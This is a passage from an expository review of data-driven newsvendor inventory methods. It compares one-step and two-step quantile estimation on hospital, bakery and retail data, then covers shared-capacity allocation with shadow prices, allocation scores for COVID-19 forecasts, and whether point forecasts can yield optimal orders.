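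The extra features are the average of past demands and the gaps between neighboring values when those demands are sorted by size. The kernel method saved 24% compared with the weekday rule, which the researchers took to represent hospital practice. But the two-step method saved 16%, so about two thirds of the gain required only ordinary regression on a few features and an assumption of normal errors. The weekday rule, as they describe it, also ignores the time of day, which all the regression and kernel methods use.

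In the retail experiment, the network trained on newsvendor cost was the cheapest method at every cost ratio. On average, a method that orders from the most similar past records cost 15% more, and a random forest, which averages many decision trees, cost 16% more. The two-step method cost 23% or 26% more. (The paper prints five averages for four methods, so the exact figure is unclear.)

This two-step method was a weak baseline, however. It estimated a separate mean and standard deviation for each combination of department, weekday and month, using only one to nine observations each time, while the network learned from all the records together. Oroojlooyjadid and colleagues did not test the same network trained on squared error with a safety margin added, so the experiment can't separate the benefit of pooling the data from the benefit of fitting in one step. They also used test-set results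 to discard weaker network designs, which favours the networks.

### How much the shape of the errors matters

In the bakery study, using past errors instead of assuming normally distributed ones changed the cost of the pooled network by at most half a percentage point at critical ratios up to 0.9. At 0.95, the normal assumption was 1.5 points cheaper, probably because few past errors are that large. The choice mattered more when the forecast was poor. For a moving average of recent demand on the same weekday, using past errors reduced the excess cost at a critical ratio of 0.8 from 17.6% to 11.7%.

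Müller reports that only about a quarter of the series passed a test for normally distributed errors, at least for the two time-series methods the researchers checked. The normal assumption was therefore usually false, but it added little to costs. The uniform example from earlier sections suggests why, and shows that a wrong distribution can do much more harm at extreme critical ratios than at moderate ones. Demand between 0 and 100 has a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of about 29. At a critical ratio of 0.9, a seller who wrongly assumes a normal distribution with these values orders 87 instead of 90, and the expected cost rises only from 45 to about 45.5. At 0.99, the same assumption leads to an order of 117, although demand never exceeds 100, and the cost is 36% above the minimum.

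### One step or two

The methods in the last three rows of the bakery table use the same features and the same kind of network, so comparing them shows the effect of fitting in one step. At critical ratios of 0.5 and 0.6, the one-step network was the cheapest of all methods, but it beat the version with past errors by no more than 0.3 points. From 0.7 upwards it was more expensive, and at 0.9 and 0.95 it did worse than exponential smoothing. The pooled decision trees had the same weakness at high ratios.

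At the 0.95 level, the one-step network's orders covered demand on 95% of days, as intended, but cost 11.2% more than the best method. As in the earlier shop example, checking how often demand was met would not have revealed the problem.

One-step fitting should help most when the spread of demand depends on the features. In the bakery data, the standard deviation of demand varied little between weekdays, so there was little to gain from one-step fitting. The researchers suspect that tuning the networks separately for each critical ratio would improve the one-step results, but they did not test this.

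The one clear exception was linear regression on single series, where one-step fitting reduced the excess cost at 0.8 from 20.1% to 11.2%. The linear model described demand poorly, and fitting it to newsvendor cost made up for part of the error. The model still cost more than exponential smoothing.

Results on the hospital data were mixed. With the basic features, two-step regression had a slightly lower average cost than linear quantile regression, 1.279 against 1.326. With the extra features, the average cost of the two-step method rose to 12.57, with a 95% confidence interval of ±10.63. The wide interval suggests a few extreme staffing levels, though Ban and Rudin do not explain the failure. Linear quantile regression had much lower costs with the same features, at 1.463 without a penalty and 1.174 with one. The pinball loss grows only in proportion to an error, while squared error lets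 a few unusual days pull the fitted line much further. Ban and Rudin warn that the kernel method may not perform best on other data.

Oroojlooyjadid and colleagues also ran simulations with known demand distributions and b five times h. Their two-step method assumed normal demand in every simulation. It beat every other method, including the neural networks, when demand was normal and the data fell into 200 groups, but it did worse than all the others when demand was uniform.

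The two-step method also adapts faster when b or h changes. Tuning the retail network took about 12 hours for each cost ratio, compared with about ten seconds for the two-step method.

### Why two steps can win

In *Estimate-Then-Optimize versus Integrated-Estimation-Optimization versus Sample Average Approximation*, Elmachtoub, Lam and colleagues (2023) prove when each of three methods has the advantage. In the two-step and one-step methods, the seller assumes that demand follows a distribution from some family, such as the exponential distributions, but does not know its parameters. The two-step method chooses the parameters that make the past data most probable (maximum likelihood), then computes the best order for them. The one-step method chooses the parameters whose orders would have cost least in the past. The third method, sample average approximation, assumes no family.

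If the family contains the true distribution, all three methods approach the best order, and their extra cost shrinks in proportion to 1/n. In large samples, the two-step method has the lowest average extra cost, followed by the one-step method and then sample average approximation, though the last two can tie. The two-step method's extra cost is also the least likely to exceed any given threshold. It has this advantage because it uses maximum likelihood, which in large samples estimates the parameters with the smallest possible variance.

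Suppose demand is exponential with an unknown mean, and the critical ratio is 0.9. The two-step seller orders 2.3 times the average of past demands. When the number of past demands, n, is large, the seller's expected extra cost is about 1.15/n of the lowest possible cost, compared with 1.95/n for the sample quantile. At a critical ratio of 0.99, the two figures are 2.3/n and 10.7/n. The two-step method does better because the average of all n demands varies less from sample to sample than the few largest demands do. In this example the one-step method ties with the sample quantile, because each possible order corresponds to exactly one mean.

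If the family does not contain the true distribution, the ranking reverses. With enough data, the extra cost of sample average approximation still falls to zero, but the other two methods may always keep some extra cost, and the two-step method keeps at least as much as the one-step method. Suppose demand is uniform between 0 and 100, but the seller still assumes it is exponential. The two-step seller correctly estimates a mean of 50, orders 115 and pays 65 instead of 45, no matter how much data there is. The one-step seller settles on a mean of 39, which is too low but gives the correct order of 90.

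Elmachtoub and colleagues extend both results to problems with constraints on the decision and to problems with features. With features, they compare only the one-step and two-step methods, because sample average approximation could choose a different order for each past day without giving any guidance for new days. The condition for the two-step method to do better also becomes harder to meet, because the assumed model must correctly describe the whole distribution of demand for every value of the features.

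A similar calculation fits the bakery results at high critical ratios. If demand is linear in the features and the noise is normal with constant spread, least squares and quantile regression estimate the same slopes. By the standard large-sample formulas, the variance of the quantile-regression slopes is 1.6 times that of the least-squares slopes at a critical ratio of 0.5, 2.9 times at 0.9 and 4.5 times at 0.95. Few observations lie near a high quantile, so estimates of it are less precise than estimates of the mean. The bakery's models were not linear and most of its errors were not exactly normal, but the disadvantage of fitting in one step also grew with the critical ratio.

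A firm rarely knows whether its demand model is right, but it can run both methods on past data not used to fit them and compare their costs at its own critical ratio.

### More recent comparisons

Instead of choosing one estimate of the demand quantile, *Collective Wisdom* (2025) combines several in a weighted average and optimises the weights. It reports substantially lower costs than existing methods in simulations, and a similar improvement on one real data set. When demand depends on features, the method averages functions of the features instead of single quantile estimates.

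Yuan and Wang (2026) study how many features a linear quantile rule needs. On synthetic and retail data, rules limited to a few features had costs competitive with those of other methods. Using fewer features could save money for a firm that pays to collect and maintain its data, but the result does not show whether one-step methods are better than two-step methods.

Müller's later study of a harder problem at the same bakery chain gives some support to his and his co-authors' finding about data. In this problem, customers buy a similar product when their first choice has sold out, so the order for one product affects how much to order of others. A one-step machine-learning method beat a traditional model on one data set and did about as well on another. Müller attributes the difference mainly to the additional data the machine-learning method could use.

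Columbia Business School's *AI Driven Nurse Staffing Can Cut Costs and Maintain Patient Access* describes a study, conducted with researchers from Hackensack University Medical Center, in which predictive analytics cut emergency-room staffing costs by more than $160 an hour, or about $1.4 million a year for one department, without meaningful changes in waiting times. Columbia Business School explains that the decision differs from a newsvendor's because a hospital sets its basic staffing early, when nurses are cheaper but patient numbers are uncertain, and can add more expensive staff later when it knows more. The saving supports combining prediction with optimisation in general, but the study does not isolate the effect of quantile forecasts.

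Many recent forecasting models produce a set of quantiles, often the nine from 0.1 to 0.9, instead of a single mean. A seller can order the quantile that matches the critical ratio. But forecasting benchmarks often average the pinball loss over all the levels, which can hide a poor forecast at the level the seller needs. For example, the one-step bakery network would look very good in a test at 0.5 and 0.6 but poor at 0.95.

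### Weaknesses of the evidence

The main comparisons use data from one hospital, one bakery chain and one retailer, and the retail data are almost thirty years old. Neither the hospital test (eight weeks) nor the bakery test (25 weeks) covers a full year. Each comparison includes many methods, so some of the best method's lead may be luck.

All three experiments also use assumed unit costs, which can change which quantile should be forecast. In the hospital study, a missing nurse costs 2.5 times the regular wage because the hospital has to call an agency. But the hospital also saves the wage of the regular nurse it did not schedule, so on wages alone the extra cost of a shortage is 1.5 regular wages and the critical ratio is 0.6, not 0.71. A higher ratio might still be right if understaffing harms patients, but the wage figures would not determine it. The bakery study tests six critical ratios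 instead of relying on one, although each test applies the same ratio to every product and store.

Savings also depend heavily on the comparison method. Oroojlooyjadid and colleagues list many forecasting papers that use the demand forecast as the order quantity, with no safety stock. They left this method out of their tests because the two-step method dominates it. In the uniform example with a critical ratio of 0.9, switching from the mean to the correct quantile saves 64%, and the crude normal safety margin described above achieves 99% of that saving. A study that reports a large gain over an unadjusted mean forecast may therefore have measured little more than the value of holding safety stock.

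Finally, the experiments treat each order separately and assume that every store or ward receives the quantity its forecast recommends. The bakery chain makes its goods in one central facility, so on a busy day the stores' combined orders may exceed what it can produce.

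## What happens when several products share a limited capacity?

When the stock of a single product is limited, the newsvendor orders the critical quantile or the limit, whichever is smaller. When several products compete for the same warehouse, budget or oven, the best order for each is still a quantile of its own demand, but the level of that quantile is below the critical ratio and depends on the demand for all the other products. A forecaster who studies one product at a time therefore can't know which quantile to estimate.

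### A separate limit for each product

Suppose a seller of one product can order at most C units. Each further unit is worth less than the one before, so expected cost is a convex function of q that falls up to the critical quantile q\* and rises after that. The best order is therefore the smaller of q\* and C. In the uniform example with b = 9 and h = 1, the best order without a limit is 90, so if the shelf has room for only 60 units, the best order is 60. A seller with a separate limit for each product can apply the same rule to each, because one product's order doesn't affect another's.

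With features, the best order is the smaller of the capacity C and the conditional quantile. The seller can fit an ordinary quantile regression at the critical ratio and reduce any forecast above C to C. If the forecast and the true quantile are both above C, the forecast error adds no cost, because the order is C either way.

This works as long as the model can represent the true quantile. The shop with the misspecified straight-line rule orders 85, 127.5 and 170 units on quiet, ordinary and market days. If its shelf holds 100, it orders 85, 100 and 100, at an average cost of 115.4. A line through 88, 94 and 100 would cost 113.7, close to the minimum of 113.3, because the shelf limits the market-day order to 100 and the line no longer has to reach 180. To find that line, the shop would have to train on the cost of the capped order, which is not a convex function of the coefficients. The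 gain here is only 1.5%, so ordinary quantile regression is usually good enough.

### One limit for all products

Suppose several products share the capacity, so that their order quantities can total at most C. Product i has unit costs bᵢ and hᵢ and a demand distribution Fᵢ. If the critical quantiles add up to C or less, the firm orders those quantities and the limit has no effect. Otherwise, it has to decide which orders to reduce and by how much.

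The standard tool for such a problem is the Lagrangian, which replaces the limit with a charge λ ≥ 0 for each unit of capacity. The firm minimises

Σ E[cost of ordering qᵢ] + λ·(Σqᵢ − C),

and for a given λ this splits into a separate problem for each product. The expected cost of product i has slope (bᵢ + hᵢ)Fᵢ(qᵢ) − bᵢ. Adding the charge λ and setting the sum to zero gives

Fᵢ(qᵢ) = (bᵢ − λ)/(bᵢ + hᵢ).

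For each product, the firm orders the quantile of demand at this lower level. If bᵢ is at most λ, it orders none of product i, because even a unit that is certain to sell saves no more than the value of the capacity it uses. The firm chooses λ so that the quantities add up to exactly C. Since expected cost is convex, quantities that meet these conditions are optimal.

The same result follows from swapping units between products. If one more unit of A saved more than the last unit of B, the firm could lower its cost by stocking one more of A and one fewer of B. At the best allocation no such swap helps, so the last unit of every product in stock saves the same amount, λ. This is the shadow price of capacity, the amount by which expected cost would fall if capacity were one unit larger.

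The charge can also be read as rent. A leftover unit costs hᵢ + λ because the firm also paid rent on it, and a unit short costs only bᵢ − λ because the firm saved the rent. These costs still add up to bᵢ + hᵢ, so the quantile level drops by λ/(bᵢ + hᵢ). The drop is larger for products with a smaller bᵢ + hᵢ, even if their critical ratios are the same. A three-product example in *Robust Sample Average Approximation* (2014) has shortage costs of 9, 6 and 3 and holding costs of 3, 2 and 1, so every critical ratio is 0.75. If capacity were scarce enough that λ equaled 1, the three levels would be 0.67, 0.63 and 0.5.

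*Evaluating infectious disease forecasts with allocation scoring rules* (Gerding, Reich and colleagues, 2023) describes the solution as well known in inventory management and gives its usual source as Hadley and Whitin's 1963 textbook *Analysis of Inventory Systems*. *The Multi-product Newsvendor Problem* (Turken, Tan and colleagues, 2012), a review, also credits the book with the Lagrangian method. In the general form given in that review, one unit of product i uses sᵢ units of the resource, and the level becomes (bᵢ − λsᵢ)/(bᵢ + hᵢ). For a limited budget, sᵢ is the purchase price. With several limits, each has its own shadow price, and the charges are summed.

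### A worked example

Two products each have demand uniform between 0 and 100. Product A has b = 9 and h = 1, and product B has b = 4 and h = 1. Their critical quantiles are 90 and 80, which would take 170 units of capacity, but the firm has only 120. At a shadow price of λ, the orders are 90 − 10λ for A and 80 − 20λ for B. They add up to 120 when λ = 5/3, which gives 73.3 units of A and 46.7 of B. These orders correspond to quantile levels of 0.733 and 0.467, well below the critical ratios of 0.9 and 0.8.

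The table compares this allocation with some simpler rules.

| Rule | A | B | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal allocation | 73.3 | 46.7 | 126.7 |
| Cut both critical quantiles by 25 | 65 | 55 | 131.9 |
| Scale both critical quantiles down in proportion | 63.5 | 56.5 | 133.9 |
| Give both products the same quantile level | 60 | 60 | 140 |
| Treat the critical quantiles as certain demand | 90 | 30 | 147.5 |
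| Treat mean demands as certain | 50 | 50 | 187.5 |

A firm that gives an optimiser the critical quantiles as if they were known demands pays about 16% more than necessary. The optimiser treats demands of 90 and 80 as certain, so each unit of A up to the 90th appears to save 9 and each unit of B appears to save 4. It therefore orders 90 units of A and leaves 30 for B. But the 90th unit of A sells on only one day in ten and saves nothing on balance, while one more unit of B would save 2.5. These forecasts would be the best ones if there were no capacity limit, so better quantile regression at the critical ratios would not help.

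Cutting both orders by 25 costs about 4% more than the optimum. As with a single product, the expected cost changes slowly near its minimum, so a rough compromise does fairly well in this example. The best allocation cuts the order for B by twice as much as the order for A. Mean forecasts do worst and leave 20 units of capacity empty, because stocking more than 50 units of either product has no benefit if demand is assumed to be exactly 50.

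The shadow price λ is the expected saving from one more unit of capacity. If the firm could rent more space at 1 per unit, it should do so until λ falls to 1, which happens at a capacity of 140. Renting these 20 extra units would cost 20 and reduce the expected cost of shortages and leftovers from 126.7 to 100. Multiplying the current λ by 20 would overstate the saving, because the first extra unit saves 1.67 but the twentieth saves only 1.

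### Why the level can't be set in advance

For a single product, the firm can calculate the critical ratio from its costs before seeing any data. Under a shared limit, λ depends on the capacity and on every product's demand distribution. If B's demand in the example were uniform between 0 and 200 instead of 0 and 100, the shadow price λ would rise to 2.6. The best order for A would then fall from 73.3 to 64, and its quantile level from 0.733 to 0.64, even though A's costs and demand had not changed.

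Cristian and colleagues, comparing forecasting methods, likewise write that when several products share a stocking constraint, the optimal solution has no closed form and a forecaster who must report a single number can't know beforehand which statistic of demand to aim for. Uniform demand does allow a closed form, because the orders are then linear functions of λ, as in the example above. In *Exact, approximate, and generic iterative models for the multi-product Newsboy problem*, Abdel-Malek and colleagues (2004) give exact formulas for that case and an iterative method for other distributions. The formulas still require the range of every product's demand.

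When products share a limited capacity, the optimal order for each is still a quantile of its demand, as in the newsvendor problem, but the quantile level is no longer known in advance. The next section covers the separate question of whether a suitable point forecast still exists for each product.

### When capacity is very tight

The rule that orders cannot be negative is easy to forget. If the firm in the example had a capacity of only 40, solving 170 − 30λ = 40 would give λ = 4.33, with orders of 46.7 units of A and −6.7 of B. The correct answer is 40 units of A, none of B and λ = 5. Turken and colleagues report that Lau and Lau (1996), in *The newsstand problem*, were among the first to notice that Hadley and Whitin's method can produce negative orders.

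*An analysis of the multi-product newsboy problem with a budget constraint* (Abdel-Malek and Montanari, 2005) divides the possible capacities into three regions. In the two-product example, the boundaries are 170 and 50.

| Capacity | λ | A | B | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 170 or more | 0 | 90 | 80 | 85 |
| 120 | 1.67 | 73.3 | 46.7 | 126.7 |
| 50 | 4 | 50 | 0 | 325 |
| 40 | 5 | 40 | 0 | 370 |

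When capacity is above 170, the limit has no effect. Between 50 and 170 the firm stocks both products, and below 50 it stocks only A. With more products, the firm drops them one at a time as capacity shrinks, starting with the product whose first unit saves the least.

A product that often has no demand drops out sooner. If nobody wants a certain spare part on 60% of days, and b = 4 and h = 1, its first unit saves only 4 − 5 × 0.6 = 1. The firm should stop stocking it once λ reaches 1, not 4. For slow-moving products like this, whose best orders are only a few units, rounding the Lagrangian solution to whole numbers can also move it far from the optimum. Hadley and Whitin suggested dynamic programming for such cases, but Turken and colleagues note that it becomes impractical with many products.

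### Searching for the shadow price

The firm can still use quantile regression, but it has to estimate quantiles at many levels for each product instead of one. It then looks for the λ at which the orders fit within the capacity C. Total orders fall as λ rises, so the firm can find λ by bisection, which repeatedly halves the interval that contains the answer. At each trial value, the firm computes the level for every product, reads off the quantile and adds up the orders. If the total is above C, λ must be higher.

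In the example, λ must lie between 0 and 9, the larger of the two shortage costs. Trial values of 4.5 and 2.25 give total orders of 45 and 102.5, which are too small, and 1.125 gives 136.25, which is too large. The fourth trial, 1.69, gives 119.4. Twenty halvings would narrow the interval to about a millionth of its original width, and no step needs new forecasts, so the search takes very little time even for thousands of products.

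Since λ is never negative, the search uses only quantile levels at or below each product's critical ratio. The far upper tail, which is the hardest part to estimate from limited data, therefore matters less than it does without a capacity limit. If capacity is tight, though, the firm may need quantiles far down in the lower tail for some products, which it would not need without the limit.

Quantile crossing matters when products share capacity, although it does no harm to a seller with one product and fixed costs. If a product's estimated 0.6 quantile is above its 0.7 quantile, total orders may rise with λ over some range, and the bisection may return a poor allocation. Sorting the quantiles or using the kernel method with a single bandwidth, as described earlier, prevents this.

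Correlations between products do not affect the total expected cost, because it is a sum of terms that each involve only one product's demand. A firm can therefore forecast each product separately and combine the forecasts only when searching for λ. *Robust Sample Average Approximation* gives some numerical support for this. Its method attaches a guarantee to the cost of a decision by testing which distributions are consistent with the data. In the three-product example, testing each product's demand separately was enough for the guarantees to converge as the data grew, although such tests generally can't identify a joint distribution.

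Without features, the firm can skip the grid of quantiles and choose all the orders together to minimise total cost over the past days, subject to the limit. This is sample average approximation again, and it is a linear program. The solver also returns λ, and each order is a sample quantile at its shifted level.

Punia, Singh and Madaan (2020), in *From predictive to prescriptive analytics*, developed a data-driven newsvendor model for several items. Punia's doctoral thesis, *Data-driven Supply Chain Forecasting and Inventory Optimization* (2020), describes this line of work most fully. Its last model combines machine learning with optimisation to handle many items under a limited capacity or budget, without assuming a shape for the demand distributions. Punia calls the quantile-regression part QR-ML and treats the capacity limit as a further step. The notation gives each item two ratios: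 its unconstrained critical ratio, and the capacity it uses divided by its marginal revenue. If marginal revenue means bᵢ + hᵢ, the shifted quantile level depends only on these two ratios and λ.

### A limit on average or a limit every day

When demand depends on features, the effect of a capacity limit also depends on whether it applies to each day or to the average over many days. A seasonal purchasing budget or a hospital's monthly allowance of agency hours limits the average, while the space on a shelf, in an oven or on a ward limits what can be allocated each day.

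Take the limit on the average first. Let qᵢ(x) be the order for product i on a day with features x, and require the average of Σqᵢ(x) over all days to be at most C. There is only one constraint, so there is only one λ. The firm adds λq to the newsvendor cost of every order. An order always equals demand minus the units short plus the units left over, so for each product

b·(units short) + h·(units left over) + λq = (b − λ)·(units short) + (h + λ)·(units left over) + λd.

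The last term does not depend on the order. The rest is the pinball loss at level (b − λ)/(b + h), multiplied by b + h. Ordinary quantile regression at the shifted levels therefore solves the problem, and the levels are the same every day. To find λ, the firm fits the regressions at different values of λ until the average total order over past days equals C.

When the capacity limit applies every day, each value of x has its own constraint and therefore its own shadow price λ(x). *From Predictive to Prescriptive Analytics* (Bertsimas and Kallus, 2015) sets up its general data-driven problem in this form, where the decision must satisfy its constraints each time the firm has observed the features.

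To see the difference in the market-day example, suppose demand for A and B are each uniform between 0 and 100 on ordinary days and between 0 and 200 on market days. Half of all days are market days, and the capacity is 120.

| Limit | Day | λ | A | B | Levels of A and B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 120 every day | Ordinary | 1.67 | 73.3 | 46.7 | 0.733 and 0.467 |
| 120 every day | Market | 3.67 | 106.7 | 13.3 | 0.533 and 0.067 |
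| 120 on average | Ordinary | 3 | 60 | 20 | 0.6 and 0.2 |
| 120 on average | Market | 3 | 120 | 40 | 0.6 and 0.2 |

Under the average limit, the firm uses 80 units of capacity on ordinary days and 160 on market days, and its expected cost is 330 a day. The daily limit raises this to 350. It also reduces the best order for B from 46.7 on ordinary days to 13.3 on market days, even though demand for B doubles and a sales forecast would suggest ordering more. The order falls because A's demand also doubles and A has the stronger claim on the space.

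No pair of fixed quantile levels can reproduce this pattern. If the firm used the levels 0.6 and 0.2 under the daily limit, it would order 160 units on market days and exceed its capacity by a third. Setting λ at 3.67 every day would keep orders within the limit, but the firm would order only 60 units on ordinary days, leaving half the space empty, and its average cost would be 430. The firm needs the whole grid of conditional quantiles and a new search for λ each day.

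The average limit is easier to forecast for, but a λ chosen from past days keeps the average within the limit only if future days are similar. In a season with more market days than usual, the firm would exhaust the budget early unless it raised λ along the way.

### Allocating a fixed supply over time

*Resource Allocation under Stochastic Demands using Shrinking Horizon Optimization* (Tzikas, Ure and colleagues, 2025) studies that kind of correction. A seller divides a fixed supply among T periods with different prices to maximize expected revenue. This is the shared-capacity problem with periods in place of products, where the shortage cost b is the period's price p and h is zero. The best initial plan gives each period the 1 − λ/p quantile of its demand, or nothing if λ is at least p. The researchers find λ by bisection.

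A plan made at the start does not use what the seller learns from demand in later periods. Tzikas and colleagues therefore commit only to the current period's allocation. After observing demand, they update the distributions of all later demands and solve the problem again for the remaining supply and periods. The shadow price λ changes each time and depends on past demands, which in effect act as features.

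Updating the plan helps only if demand in one period can be used to predict later demand. Tzikas and colleagues prove that when demands are independent, the updated plan is the same as the original one. This result also relies on their model's assumption that the supply shrinks by the amount allocated, not the amount sold, so a seller can't carry unsold stock from a bad week into the next. That assumption suits staff hours or perishable goods better than durable goods.

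The tests of the method used simulated demands with strong positive and negative correlations between periods, and a supply between 30% and 60% of total mean demand. The table gives average revenue over 100 trials.

| Method | 20 periods | 100 periods | 200 periods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan fixed at the outset | 36,644 | 227,780 | 386,890 |
| Plan updated every period | 39,426 | 249,393 | 415,716 |
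| Perfect knowledge of demand | 41,185 | 256,823 | 425,021 |

Updating the plan raised revenue by 7 to 10%, which is between 61 and 76% of the gain that perfect knowledge would bring. These figures favour the method because the researchers gave it the true joint distribution of demand. A real seller would have to estimate conditional quantiles for every later period at every step, and the simulations do not measure how much of the gain would remain after estimation errors.

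### Judging forecasts by the allocations they lead to

When a forecast is used to divide a scarce resource, its accuracy for each place or product separately may be a poor guide to its value. Gerding and colleagues study this for epidemics, where an agency divides K units of a resource, such as ventilators, among several regions to minimise total unmet need. Unmet need counts equally in every region and unused units cost nothing, so h = 0 and b is the same for all regions. The shifted levels (b − λ)/b are then identical, and the best allocation gives every region the same chance of having enough. This equal-level rule depends on the equal costs. In the two-product example above, where the costs differ, it gave 60 units to each product and cost about 11% more than the optimum.

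The allocation score is the unmet need left by the allocation that would be best if a forecast were correct, minus the unmet need that nobody could have avoided with K units. Suppose a forecast has exponentially distributed needs with means 1 and 4 in two regions, and K = 10. For exponential distributions, the best allocation is proportional to the means, so the regions get 2 and 8 units. If the actual needs are 1 and 10, two units of need go unmet. Even with perfect foresight, one unit would have gone unmet, so the score is 1, where 0 is the best possible.

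A forecast with means of 2 and 8 would lead to the same allocation, and so the same score, as one with means of 1 and 4, although it predicts twice as much need. The allocation score depends on how well a forecast captures the relative needs of the regions, so an error that inflates all of them by the same factor doesn't change it.

Gerding and colleagues applied the allocation score to forecasts of hospital admissions in the United States between November 2021 and February 2022, around the first Omicron wave of COVID-19. Research teams had submitted two-week-ahead forecasts for every state to a shared archive, the COVID-19 Forecast Hub, as 23 quantiles from 0.01 to 0.99. Gerding and colleagues assumed a hypothetical supply of 15,000 units and compared the allocation score with the weighted interval score, the usual measure for such forecasts, which amounts to a weighted average of pinball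 losses over all the levels. The table gives results for 3 January 2022, when admissions totalled 19,581. Lower scores are better.

| Method | Allocation score | Weighted interval score |
|---|---|---|
| CU-select | 669 | 133 |
| Allocation by population | 865 | not defined |
| Ensemble of the submitted models | 873 | 159 |
| USC-SI_kJalpha | 995 | 91 |
| JHUAPL-Bucky | 1,358 | 102 |

JHUAPL-Bucky had the second-best interval score of the ten models that week but the third-worst allocation score. Its forecasts were closer to the outcomes in many states, but allocating by them would have sent too much to Pennsylvania and Michigan and too little to Florida and California. CU-select's forecasts were generally too low, which the interval score penalises heavily, but their proportions between states were more accurate.

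Over 13 weeks the two scores ranked the models in broadly similar ways, and the same four models led on both. The ensemble had the best average allocation score, 389, against 464 for dividing the supply by population. No individual model did better than dividing by population, so having 23 forecast quantiles for every state did not guarantee a better allocation. The evidence covers one wave and mostly one supply level, 15,000. The supply level matters because the forecasts differed most in value when supply was close to total need. With far too little or far more than enough, almost any allocation was about as good as any other.

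The researchers also point out a technical weakness. The best allocation usually falls between the 23 levels, so they had to fill in the rest of each distribution with smooth curves between the submitted quantiles and normal tails beyond them. The teams did not know that anyone would use their forecasts this way. A score is proper if forecasters can do no better on average than to report what they believe, and Gerding and colleagues prove that their score, applied after the fact to quantiles, is not proper. For example, a team that expected a long upper tail would have received an allocation based on a normal one.

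The score becomes proper if the organisers announce the capacity K and the method of filling in the distributions beforehand. Forecasters could then work out the allocation they consider best and arrange their submission to produce it, for instance by reporting each state's allocation as its median. Those medians add up to K, so the procedure would allocate exactly those amounts. Gerding and colleagues suggest asking for the allocations directly, so that forecasters need not distort their distributions. Either way, one number per state is enough, but a forecaster needs all the distributions and the capacity to work it out.

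## Can one point forecast still give the optimal decision under a capacity limit?

With newsvendor costs, one point forecast per product can still lead an optimiser to the best allocation, whatever the demand distribution and capacity. As in the epidemic example, the proof has the forecaster report the best allocation itself. Finding such forecasts is harder than proving that they exist.

### Why a suitable forecast exists

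Cristian and colleagues prove the result for costs they call loss-type objectives. Write g(q, u) for the cost of decision q when the outcome is u, and P for the set of decisions the firm may take. The objective is loss-type if a firm that knows the outcome will be u does best by choosing q = u. The newsvendor cost is loss-type when b and h are both positive, since an order equal to demand costs nothing and any other order costs something.

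Their Proposition 1 covers any distribution of u. Let q\* be the decision in P with the lowest expected cost, E[g(q, u)]. If q\* is used as the forecast and treated as certain, the problem becomes minimising g(q, q\*) over P. Because the objective is loss-type, the solution is q\*.

In the two-product example with a capacity of 120, the best orders are 73.3 units of A and 46.7 of B. An optimiser given these quantities as certain demands returns them as the orders, because they fill the capacity exactly and incur no shortage or surplus cost.

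The proposition as stated does not cover this example, because it requires every outcome to be a decision the firm could take, and total demand for A and B exceeds the capacity of 120 on 32% of days. If the firm knew demand would be 90 for A and 80 for B, it would order 90 and 30. The proof still works because it uses the condition only at q\*, which is always an allowed decision. It is enough that a firm certain of an outcome q in P would choose q.

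Under this reading, the same two steps work for any form of limit, including several budgets at once, minimum batch sizes and orders in whole boxes. The cost does not have to be convex.

*Sufficient Decision Proxies for Decision-Focused Learning* (Schutte, Veviurko and colleagues, 2025) compares the costs of the best decision, the decision that follows from the best possible point forecast, and the decision that follows from the mean. Each cost is at most as large as the next. In the two-product example they are 126.7, 126.7 and 187.5. The first two are equal because a firm can arrive at any allowed allocation by using it as the forecast. In other problems, some decisions don't follow from any point forecast. *Decision-Focused Bias Correction for Fluid Approximation* (Er and Liu, 2025) gives examples for newsvendor networks, which a later section covers.

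### The forecast is the decision under another name

Finding 73.3 and 46.7 requires first solving the allocation problem, using both demand distributions and the capacity. *Forecasting Outside the Box* (2024) reaches a similar conclusion for a class of problems in which the firm can still react once it knows the outcome. A single best scenario exists for these problems, but it depends on the optimal solution, so finding it is as hard as solving the original problem. Proposition 1 therefore shows that a suitable point forecast exists but does not give a quantile level at which to estimate it.

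The suitable forecast is also not unique. When the forecasts add up to more than 120, the optimiser fills A's forecast first, because A has the higher shortage cost, and B gets the rest. With a forecast of 73.3 for A, any forecast of 46.7 or more for B leads to the best orders, including 80, which is B's critical quantile, and 1,000, which exceeds any possible demand. End-to-end training may equally well find a different forecast from the one in Cristian and colleagues' proof, although they write that it would find exactly that one.

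Adding products reduces this freedom. The optimiser stocks them in order of shortage cost, and only the last product it stocks, along with any product not worth stocking, can have a range of suitable forecasts. Every other product needs a forecast equal to its best order.

Forecasts that are equally good at one capacity can differ in quality at another. The table shows the expected cost if the firm trains its forecasts for a capacity of 120 and the capacity then changes.

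| Capacity | Best orders of A and B | Lowest cost | Cost with forecasts 73.3 and 46.7 | Cost with forecasts 73.3 and 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 66.7 and 33.3 | 166.7 | 170.0 | 170.0 |
| 120 | 73.3 and 46.7 | 126.7 | 126.7 | 126.7 |
| 150 | 83.3 and 66.7 | 91.7 | 126.7 | 99.2 |
| 170 | 90 and 80 | 85.0 | 126.7 | 98.9 |

If the capacity rises to 150, a firm that forecasts 73.3 and 46.7 leaves 30 units of space empty and pays 38% more than it needs to. It would have to retrain its model for the new capacity, while a firm with a grid of quantiles for each product only has to search for a new shadow price. The first firm could also make capacity a feature and train on many values of it, because it can calculate what any past demand would have cost under any capacity.

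Even if the forecast is just the decision, using an optimiser has two advantages over training a model to output the orders. Muñoz and colleagues point out that a model that outputs orders may break the limit on a new day. An optimiser always returns an allowed decision, however bad the forecast. Using an optimiser also makes some forecasts easier to learn. In the market-day example with a limit of 120 every day, a model of the orders has to learn that the order for B falls when demand for B doubles. With an optimiser, a constant forecast of 80 for B is suitable on both kinds of day, and only the forecast for A has to change, from 73.3 to 106.7.

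The model must still be able to represent that change. If the firm codes quiet, ordinary and market days as 0, 1 and 2, as the shop did in the earlier example, the forecasts for A should be 73.3, 73.3 and 106.7. These do not lie on a straight line, so a linear model again cannot produce all three.

Cristian and colleagues stress that a point forecast needs far fewer parameters than a distributional one, because the number of possible joint outcomes can grow exponentially with the number of products. The saving is smaller for the capacitated newsvendor, where correlations between products do not affect the optimal decision. A firm with 50 products and 20 quantile levels needs 1,000 numbers a day, compared with 50 for point forecasts.

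### Training a forecast on the cost of its orders

End-to-end training searches for a suitable forecast without computing the best decision first. For each past day, the model makes its forecasts, the optimiser turns them into orders, and actual demand determines what those orders would have cost. Gradient descent then moves each forecast a little in the direction that lowers the cost. This requires calculating how the orders change with the forecasts.

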